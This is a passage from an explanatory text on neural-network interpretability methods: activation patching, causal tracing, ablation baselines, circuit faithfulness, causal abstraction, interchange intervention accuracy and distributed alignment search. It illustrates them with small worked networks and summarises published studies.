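Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves $m$ unchanged and 1 if it restores $m$ to its clean value. It can also be negative or greater than 1.

The smudged 3 got a probability of 0.90 of being an 8 and 0.08 of being a 3, so its logit difference is $\log(0.08/0.90)$, or −2.42. Suppose the clean 3 gets 0.01 for 8 and 0.98 for 3, which gives a logit difference of 4.58. The gap between the two images is then 7.00, so a patch that raises the smudged 3's logit difference to 0 has a recovery of 2.42/7.00, or about 0.35. Any higher recovery gives the label 3, unless some other digit is more probable than both, so a patch can fix the label while recovering only about a third of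 the gap.

In the running network we can write down the recovery for hidden unit $j$:

$$\frac{(V_{3j} - V_{8j})\,(h_j^{\text{clean}} - h_j^{\text{corrupted}})}{\sum_i (V_{3i} - V_{8i})\,(h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_i^{\text{corrupted}})}$$

The 128 recoveries add up to exactly 1, and we could calculate every result from the weights and the first two runs, without patching. With a second hidden layer, the simplest way to find the first layer's recoveries is to run the patches.

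The formula is unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly the same. A looped 2 and a plain 2 both get the label 2, so the denominator may be close to zero. A tiny change in the output could then count as a recovery of 5 or −5. To use those pairs, we would need an $m$ that the loop affects.

### From a drug trial to a language model

The method comes from medicine and social science. In a 2001 example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the *mediator*. Pearl's mediation analysis separates the two effects.

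Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of a language model (a network that predicts the next word of a text) as mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. They then kept "nurse" in the text but set one unit to the value it has for "man", and measured how much the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" changed.

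To put this in general terms, write $Y(x, z)$ for the output when the input is $x$ and we hold the mediator at $z$, and $Z(x)$ for the mediator's normal value on input $x$. The total effect and the natural indirect effect are

$$TE = Y(x_{\text{clean}}, Z(x_{\text{clean}})) - Y(x_{\text{corrupted}}, Z(x_{\text{corrupted}}))$$

$$NIE = Y(x_{\text{corrupted}}, Z(x_{\text{clean}})) - Y(x_{\text{corrupted}}, Z(x_{\text{corrupted}}))$$

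so recovery is simply $NIE/TE$. For people, these quantities are hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a network, we can simply do both runs.

Language models of this type have *attention heads*, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. In the smallest standard GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them. The other 134 can still matter, because many heads reduced the effect and partly cancelled the others. The joint effect of all the heads was close to the sum of their separate effects, differing by 0.7% to 11.3%.

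The name "causal tracing" comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a larger version of GPT-2 a thousand factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that encode the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's state at a single point, layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points, or 47% of the drop. Restoring feed-forward outputs there raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

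Meng and colleagues also restored an early state while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the effect had passed through the feed-forward layers. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject. This claim about what those layers compute goes further than showing that they matter. Researchers now also call the whole family of methods "activation patching", whether or not the methods use noise.

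### An exclusive-or network in full

Even in a network with two hidden units, the recoveries can be misleading. The network takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
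| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In this network, $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, and $h_2$ is active only when both are on. The output is the count, minus 2 when $h_2$ is active.

Take (0,1) as the clean input and (1,1) as the corrupted one. The output should go from 0 back to 1.

- Patching $h_1$ changes it from 2 to 1, so $y = 1 - 2 = -1$, and the recovery is −1.
- Patching $h_2$ changes it from 1 to 0, so $y = 2 - 0 = 2$, and the recovery is 2.
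- Patching both gives $y = 1$, and the recovery is 1.

The network can't output 1 without $h_1$, because $h_2$ can only lower the output. From these numbers alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that $h_1$ works against the correct answer and that $h_2$ produces it twice over.

The single patches put the hidden layer in states that no real input produces: (1, 1) after the patch to $h_1$, and (2, 0) after the patch to $h_2$. Even inputs other than 0 and 1 couldn't produce these states, because $h_1 = 1$ requires the inputs to add up to 1, which makes $h_2 = 0$, and $h_1 = 2$ requires a sum of 2, which makes $h_2 = 1$. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common argument for patching, that it sets each component only to values the component really takes. This is true of each activation separately, but in the exclusive-or network it isn't true of the pair.

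The result also depends on which corrupted input we choose. With (0,0) in place of (1,1), $h_1$ does all the work and $h_2$ does none:

| Corrupted input | Patch $h_1$ | Patch $h_2$ | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two pairs makes things worse, because $h_1$ then looks irrelevant. Researchers normally report average recovery over many pairs, and this average can hide a unit that helps on some pairs and hurts on others.

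### What to put in an activation's place

Ablation has the same problem, since something has to take the place of the unit's activation. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average over a set of inputs, its minimum, or its value on another input picked at random. In the exclusive-or network, $h_1$ has an average of 1 over the four inputs, and $h_2$ has an average of 0.25. (The minimum is 0 for both, so here it is the same as zero ablation.)

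| Input | Intact output | $h_1$ at 0 | $h_1$ at its mean | $h_2$ at 0 | $h_2$ at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |

For the input (0,1), zero ablation suggests that the output depends entirely on $h_1$, but mean ablation shows no dependence because $h_1$ already equals its mean.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is a unit's default value. Many ReLU units are often at zero, so the objection is weaker for them, although zero ablation still causes an error in one of the digit networks discussed later. The mean can be an unnatural value too. Mueller borrows an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two units always lie on a circle, so their joint mean is the centre, a point the activations never reach.

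### Restoring and destroying

So far we have restored clean values in a corrupted run. We can also put corrupted values into a clean run and measure what fraction of the gap is lost. In a layer that feeds straight into a weighted sum, such as the hidden layer of either example network, the fraction lost always equals the fraction restored. The two can differ widely if there is another nonlinearity between the layer and the output.

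Suppose two units $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. In one network, a later unit's output $y$ is 1 only when both are 1, so $y = \max(0, a + b - 1)$. In another network, $a$ and $b$ are duplicates and $y$ is 1 when either is 1, so $y = \min(1, a + b)$.

| Network | Restoring one unit recovers | Destroying one unit loses | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
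| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we only restore, we miss both units in the network that needs both. If we only destroy, we miss both duplicates, even though one of them must be working for the network to output 1. Restoring tests whether a unit is enough when everything else is corrupted, and destroying tests whether the network can do without it when everything else is intact.

Mueller illustrates the duplicates with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so on a simple counterfactual test neither rock broke it. To find such causes, Mueller recommends both lowering a component's activation when it is high and raising it when it is low.

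The thorough alternative is to test groups of units. In the running network, a computer can test all 8,128 pairs of hidden units and all 341,376 triples, but not every possible group. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Mueller concedes that when several parts of a network push the output the same way, their effects usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Nobody had yet shown in a large language model that several components were active at once and that each was enough alone to produce the output. In the running network, destroying one of two identical units always changes the logits if its output weights differ between digits, though the label may well stay the same.

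#### Self-repair

A backup can also be inactive until another component is disrupted. Suppose $a = x$ in one layer, $b = \text{ReLU}(x - a)$ in the next, and $y = a + b$. For $x = 1$, the network has $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $y = 1$. If we set $a$ to zero, $b$ rises to 1 and $y$ is still 1. Because $b$ compensates for the loss of $a$, the ablation doesn't reveal that $y$ normally gets its value from $a$.

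Mueller cites two reports of this in language models. Wang and colleagues described backup attention heads in 2023, and McGrath and colleagues described what they called the Hydra effect the same year. Mueller says that ordinary ablation would find the main component but not the backup. That seems right only if the repair is incomplete. In the example the repair is complete, so ablating $a$ alone does not change the output.

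Restoring does find $a$, since setting $a$ to 1 with $x = 0$ as the corrupted input gives a recovery of 1. But $b$ is 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs, so patching it in either direction has no effect. To find $b$, we have to ablate $a$ first and then see what changes when we also ablate $b$. We can measure the direct effect of $a$ by ablating it while holding $b$ at its original value of 0, which makes $y$ fall to 0.

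The hidden units are all in one layer and don't affect each other, so when one is removed from the running network, the others can't change to make up for it. If the label stays the same, the remaining units must already have been enough to produce it.

#### Causes that act only on other causes

A component can matter to an intermediate step without affecting the final output. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. If we include only components that change the output, we may leave out the ones that explain how an important unit gets its value.

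Mueller shows this with a small language model, Pythia 70M, in which earlier work had found a component that helped continue numbered lists. In the published circuit, nothing led into that component. Mueller used the component's activation as $m$ instead of the model's output. This revealed a chain of earlier components, some responding to particular numbers, some to sequences of numbers, and some only to increasing sequences.

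### Ways of corrupting an image

For a clean 3, the corrupted input could be any of these:

- the same image with random noise added to the pixels
- somebody else's handwritten 8
- the same 3 with its two gaps closed
- the same 3 with an *adversarial* change, one that is too small for people to notice but that someone has calculated to produce a wrong label

An 8 in someone else's handwriting will differ from the 3 in slant, thickness and position as well as in its loops, so a unit that responds to any of these might have a high recovery. Closing the gaps in the 3 changes much less, so a high recovery is better evidence that the unit has something to do with the gaps. Noise damages the whole image and may produce one unlike anything in the training set.

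Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with substitution. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added noise to the name, as Meng and colleagues had done, or changed it to "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in the larger GPT-2. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but not with substitution, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But noise doesn't always exaggerate. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, substitution gave sharper results.

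Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", "John" became the right answer, and the heads attended to it in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention gave a recovery of 1.04 after substitution but only 0.49 after noise. So noise seems to have broken the mechanism they were trying to study, although they call this evidence tentative.

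The results also depend on which part of the input we corrupt. Substituting the second "John" revealed only one of the three copying heads, while corrupting the other two names revealed all three with almost every method. Similarly, closing the gaps in the digit 3 could reveal different units than erasing its middle stroke would.

Little of this work uses images. In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project at Stanford, Rathi and Yu traced adversarial changes to 256 photographs through GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier. For each photograph, they patched every filter (a set of units that apply the same pattern detector at every position) and took the one with the greatest recovery. The best filter's recovery averaged about 0.2, but 184 different filters were best for at least one photograph. They still found 54 different best filters when they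 attacked the same photograph with 256 different target labels, and 87 when they attacked 256 photographs with the same target label.

Rathi and Yu report that the best filter's recovery was significantly above zero, but the largest of thousands of recovery scores is likely to be above zero anyway. The variety of best filters is more informative, because it suggests that adversarial changes don't do their damage in any one place in the network. Nearly all the best filters were in later layers, which they take to mean that the network processes the clean and altered images alike in the earlier layers. But the change could also affect many early filters slightly, so that restoring any one recovers almost nothing.

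### The choice of metric

We could also use the probability of the right answer as $m$, as Meng and colleagues did, but a probability can't fall below zero, whereas the logit difference has no lower limit. The classifier gives the smudged 3 only a 0.08 probability of being a 3, so a patch can lower it by at most 0.08, which is a recovery of −0.08/0.90, or −0.09. No unit can score lower than this, however strongly it pushes against 3.

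Zhang and Nanda observed this in the names task, where two attention heads were known to make the right answer less likely. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The right name's probability was 0.03 after corruption, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the threshold was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. With a stronger corruption, which left a probability of only 0.0005, neither head was detected using probability, but both were still detected using the logit difference.

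They therefore recommend the logit difference, which is also unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. A unit that raises the logits for 3 and 8 by the same amount may help rule out a 1, but it doesn't help tell 3 from 8.

Another choice is how much to patch at once. Meng and colleagues often restored several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. Such a peak reflects the effect of the whole group, so we can't attribute it to the middle layer alone.

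### Where to look and where to edit

Meng and colleagues reasoned that the best place to change something in a network should be where tracing shows it is stored. They developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They used tracing to choose the layer, and ROME worked well.

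In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the reasoning fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, they compared the recovery at a layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the recovery raised this only to 94.8%.

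Those percentages come from a case with little variation for tracing to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much of it unexplained, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

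Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that has built up at others, and that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. The bias $c_3$ on the running network's output for 3 is a simple example of this difference. Raising it would change the smudged 3's label back to 3, and would probably relabel some 8s as 3s too. Tracing would never identify this bias, though, because it is the same for every image. Copying it from the clean run to the corrupted run changes nothing, so its recovery is always 0.

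Meng and colleagues' edits worked, but so did edits at layers where tracing had found little. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where information is located. The tracing results may still be correct about where the information is during a forward pass.

### Testing whole circuits

Most recent work looks for a *circuit*, a set of units or connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour by itself. In their benchmark for such methods, Mueller and colleagues ablate everything outside the proposed circuit $C$, usually by giving it values from a corrupted input, and calculate

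$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. With corrupted values, this is the recovery formula again, with the whole circuit as the patch. They call it *faithfulness*.

People had used faithfulness for two purposes, which the benchmark scores separately. A method ranks all the connections by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. The first score is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, which is larger when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuits match the whole network more closely. A circuit that leaves out everything that works against the right answer can have an $f$ well above 1. In the exclusive-or network, patching $h_2$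 alone gives an $f$ of 2, which would be excellent by the first score and bad by the second.

Patching every connection separately takes a long time, so many methods use *attribution patching*. It multiplies the difference between an activation's clean and corrupted values by the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation, which estimates the effects of all the patches at once. In the benchmark, attribution methods were among the best at finding circuits. The other half of the benchmark concerns which features of a layer carry a given variable, and there the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary units.

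*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which many methods came close to matching the whole network. One test network had a circuit built into it, so its correct connections were known. For that network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should get about 0.5.

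| Method | Distance from the whole network, names task in GPT-2 (0 is best) | Finding the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution with corrupted values | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Same, slopes averaged over a range of inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Same, slopes averaged over a range of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The columns are for different networks, so the comparison is only rough. Attribution with mean ablation was far behind the other methods at matching GPT-2's behaviour, where it was at a disadvantage because the test used corrupted values. But it was better than two of them at finding the connections that were really there. This suggests that a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour almost perfectly without containing quite the right parts.

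One of the competing teams noticed that some connections got positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others, as $h_1$ does in the exclusive-or network when the corrupted input changes. Dropping these connections was part of an approach that did especially well at matching the whole network. But such a filter would also drop $h_1$, which is essential to the exclusive-or network. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping unstable connections may suppress parts with strong but inconsistent effects, which might improve the score without necessarily improving the explanation.

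*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures completeness as well as faithfulness. *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour remains after ablating only the circuit, so a perfect score is 0. It helps detect duplicates that the circuit leaves out. If either $a$ or $b$ alone is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit containing only $a$ has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because $b$ still produces the behaviour when $a$ is ablated.

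They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". A circuit of about 200 feed-forward units scored almost perfectly on both tests, using mean ablation and sentences they had held back from the search. Earlier comparisons had used the feed-forward layers' outputs, which are weighted sums of the units. Using the units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This helps anyone who wants to study single units, but the tasks were simple and the sentences followed fixed patterns. The scores also don't show what any of the 200 units computes.

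### What a result licenses

A positive result from restoring a unit shows only that, on these pairs of inputs and with everything else at its corrupted value, changing the unit from its corrupted value to its clean one closed this much of the gap in $m$. The network may not need the unit, since another unit may duplicate it, and the unit may have a different effect with another corrupted input. A negative recovery also doesn't mean that a unit is harmful, as $h_1$ shows.

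A result of zero means only that the change made no difference in that setting. The unit might depend on another unit that is still corrupted, it might have had the same value in both runs, or $m$ might have had no room to change. Getting zero from both restoring and destroying the unit, with several kinds of corrupted input, is much better evidence that it is irrelevant, though an inactive backup unit can also give zero in all of these tests.

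No set of recoveries from a single pair can show what a unit computes. Compare the exclusive-or network with this one:

$$k_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 1), \qquad k_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad y = k_1 - 2k_2$$

The second network ignores $x_2$, and its output is 1 when $x_1$ is 0 and 0 when $x_1$ is 1. Its hidden units are at 1 and 0 on the clean input (0,1) and at 2 and 1 on the corrupted input (1,1), the same values as in the first network. Every patch therefore gives the same result in both networks. Patching the first unit gives −1, patching the second gives 2, and patching both gives 1. Yet $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, while $k_1$ just adds 1 to $x_1$. The input (0,0) is enough to tell the networks apart, because their outputs for it differ. To show that $h_1$ counts, we have to state that hypothesis in advance and then make swaps that could disprove it.

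## Testing a proposed algorithm against a network

If $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on, then copying $h_1$ from a run on (0,0) into a run on (0,1) should lower the count from 1 to 0, and so lower the output from 1 to 0. The output does drop to 0. Copying $k_1$ between the same two inputs in the other network leaves the output at 1, so $k_1$ isn't a count.

*Causal abstraction* generalises this check. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network so that changing the variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat causal tracing, circuit analysis and many related methods as special cases of this idea. They see the main difficulty as telling whether a simple algorithm faithfully summarises what the weights do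 or only seems plausible.

### Adding three digits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that takes three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third, so we could guess that the network does the same:

$$S = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad \text{output} = S + w$$

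We also have to specify where in the network these variables are, for instance $S$ in one group of units, $L_1$, and $w$ in another, $L_2$. The *alignment map* is the function that matches parts of a layer to variables. Here it just picks out units.

We test the hypothesis with an *interchange intervention*, which is a patch between two ordinary inputs, made in the algorithm and in the network at the same time. Take (1,2,3) as the base input and (4,5,6) as the source:

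1. Run the algorithm on the source and store $S = 4 + 5 = 9$.
2. Run it on the base with $S$ set to 9. The output is $9 + 3 = 12$ instead of the usual 6.
3. Run the network on the source and store the activations in $L_1$.
4. Run it on the base with those activations copied into $L_1$, and see whether the output is 12.

If $L_1$ held only the first digit, the output would be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$.

One swap is weak evidence, though. The output would also be 12 if $L_1$ held $y + z$ ($1 + 5 + 6$), because each digit of the source is 3 more than the corresponding digit of the base. The source (4,6,9) is a better choice because the output would be 13 if $L_1$ holds $x + y$, 16 if it holds $y + z$, and 15 if it holds $x + z$. The 1,000 possible inputs make a million ordered pairs, and the definition requires the right output for every pair. It requires the same for $w$ and $L_2$.

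The activations in $L_1$ may still vary with $z$, and in a fully connected network they almost certainly will. The hypothesis only requires that this variation does not affect the output. A very simple algorithm can therefore be a correct abstraction of a network in which every unit depends on every input.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the share they pass. Write $A(b,s)$ for the algorithm's output on base $b$ when one variable takes its value from source $s$, and $N(b,s)$ for the network's output after the matching swap. If $X$ is the set of inputs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is

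$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \,\in\, X} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b,s) = A(b,s)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. In practice, people estimate this from a random sample of pairs. A score of 1 for every variable means, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) puts it, that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network, although a different algorithm might also score 1.

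A network can be right about every input and still fall short on IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. Only (1,1) exceeds this threshold, with a sum of 1.05, so the network correctly computes whether both inputs are on. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds $x_1$ and $h_2$ holds $x_2$. If we copy $h_1$ from (1,0) into (0,1), the algorithm has both variables at 1 and outputs "yes", but the network gets $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$ and outputs "no". Their outputs differ on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, 16 for each unit, so the IIA is 81.25%.

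The IIA would still be 75% if the swaps had no effect on the network, because most swaps don't change the right answer. An IIA means little without a baseline like this.

It is also debatable how much the six failures count against the hypothesis. None of the four inputs produces the state (0.45, 0.5), so it occurs only under intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that use values the model actually produces. Interchange interventions meet this condition for each variable separately, but the combination of values may still be one the model never produces, as in the exclusive-or network.

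### Four digits and a pointer

In a test from the same work, each input is a two-by-two grid of MNIST digits, and the top left digit determines which of the others is the right answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom right. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the label of each digit and uses the top left label to choose among the other three. It assumes the digits are already labelled, so the test covers only what the network does with the labels.

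The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test images include these missing cases to test whether the network can handle them.

Geiger and colleagues used a ResNet18 convolutional network and chose the alignment by hand. They divided the layer just after the first pooling step into quadrants and matched each one to the label of the digit in the same quadrant of the image. They trained a network in the ordinary way and also used *interchange intervention training*, in which the loss also penalises wrong outputs after swaps. Some swaps moved a digit's activations to a different quadrant.

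| Training | Correct answers, training images | Correct answers, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Extra images made by swapping quadrants | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Activation swaps, same quadrant only | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Activation swaps, any quadrant | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |

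The test images show that the ordinary network hadn't learned a general version of the pointer algorithm, even though its 88.80% looks like good evidence that it learned the algorithm. The baseline is high here too, because two of the four digits in any base image are neither the pointer nor the digit it points to, so at least half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer.

A high IIA at this layer also calls for caution because, after only one pooling step, the activations in a quadrant are still close to a copy of that part of the image. If we swapped parts of the image itself, any network that answered the new images correctly would pass the test. So the high IIA shows that the rest of the network uses a quadrant only for its digit's identity, but not that the network has already identified the digit. Aligning the variables with later layers, where the network would more plausibly have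 done so, was ineffective.

The swaps between quadrants matter for the earlier question about concepts because, under the Generality Constraint, a network with a concept of three should be able to use it wherever a 3 occurs. Without the swaps, the network got almost none of the test images right. With them, it seems to have something closer to a common state for three, although the training imposed this.

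A network can perform well without having the intended structure. When Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge how two sentences are logically related, adding extra examples made its answers excellent but left its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) very low.

### Distributed alignment search

So far the alignment has matched variables to whole units. If a variable is spread over many units as a direction, swapping units will miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method that learns which directions to swap.

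Suppose we think that $k$ directions in a layer hold the variable. DAS starts with a rotation $R$ of the layer's activations, and the first $k$ coordinates after rotation are the candidates. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, which gives the activations $h$ and $h'$.
2. Rotate both, copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back. With $D$ as the matrix that keeps those $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the result is
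$$h^* = h + R^\top D\,(Rh' - Rh)$$
3. Continue the forward pass from $h^*$ and calculate the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap.
4. Adjust $R$ to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights alone.

Finally, we measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

With $k = 1$, the method searches for a single direction $d$ of length 1, and the swap gives $h^* = h + (d \cdot h' - d \cdot h)\,d$. In the running network, this changes the logit for digit $m$ by $(d \cdot h' - d \cdot h)(V_m \cdot d)$.

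If an algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also describes a block for activity that has no effect on behaviour. In the original version, the user must choose $k$ by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) makes the block boundaries learnable too, which also speeds up the search for large networks.

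Distributed alignment search (DAS) still requires the user to supply the algorithm. This makes it hard to apply to a plain digit classifier, because nobody has a convincing algorithm for telling a 3 from an 8. Most tests use tasks like addition, where the candidate algorithms are obvious.

In its first two experiments, DAS found perfect alignments, one for whether two things are equal and one for whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"). But the researchers could divide the part of the layer that seemed to hold entailment into parts for the identities of the words. So at that point the network may have only held both words, without having worked out the relation between them, just as a quadrant of the early layer in ResNet18 holds the picture of the digit. The researchers couldn't divide the state for equality in this way, which is better evidence that the network computes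 equality.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic problem, which they called an "interpretability illusion". According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), they showed that swapping a subspace (a set of directions) can change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature being studied.

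A network with three hidden units is enough to see how this works. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, and it simply copies the input to the output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_3$$

The output gets its value from $h_1$. The unit $h_2$ carries the same information but has no effect on the output. The unit $h_3$ could affect the output, but it is 0 for both inputs.

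Now let $d$ be the direction $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives $h_2$ and $h_3$ equal weight. Swapping along $d$ from $x = 1$ into $x = 0$ changes the hidden layer from (0, 0, 0) to (0, ½, ½), and the output becomes 1. Swapping from $x = 0$ into $x = 1$ changes it from (1, 1, 0) to (1, ½, −½), and the output becomes 0. Swaps between equal inputs change nothing. The IIA is therefore 100%, although $d$ doesn't involve $h_1$.

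The swap works because $d$ connects the information in $h_2$ to the influence of $h_3$. The difference in $h_2$ determines the size of the change, and the change also alters $h_3$, which never varies on these inputs without the swap. Swapping $h_2$ alone or $h_3$ alone has no effect.

Swapping $h_1$ also scores 100%, so nothing in the loss makes DAS prefer it to $d$. In fact, a direction $(a, b, c)$ of length 1 gives the right output for every swap whenever

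$$(a + b)(a + 2c) = 1$$

and infinitely many directions satisfy this. Erasing $d$ doesn't expose the problem either, because for $x = 1$ it also pushes $h_3$ to −½ and the output to 0. What does expose it is setting both $h_2$ and $h_3$ to zero. The output stays correct for both inputs, so the network doesn't need anything in the plane that contains $d$.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, as Sutter and colleagues summarize it, that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, not necessarily from a fundamental flaw. They also argued, as did Jørgensen and colleagues (2025), that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, $d$ meets the definition of causal abstraction perfectly. If a cause is anything we can manipulate to control the output in the predicted way, $d$ is as good a cause as $h_1$.

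Part of this dispute is about what we want to use $d$ for. Someone who only wants to control the output can use it, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally gets from $x$ to $y$. That person needs a further test even when IIA is perfect, such as the one that zeroes both units. Wu and colleagues' objection about evaluation is harder to assess with a constructed example, which shows only that such directions can exist. We would have to measure how often DAS finds them in trained networks.

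### Any algorithm, any network

The illusion can occur even when the alignment map is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. For Sutter and colleagues, an alignment map can be any function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates and that we can undo afterwards. We then swap some of the new coordinates and convert back to activations. They prove that if there is no other restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

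1. **Countable inputs.** We could in principle list all the possible inputs. This is true of digital images, since there are only finitely many of a given size.
2. **No collisions.** Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes that output the clear winner.
4. **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
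5. **Success.** The network gives the right answer for every input.

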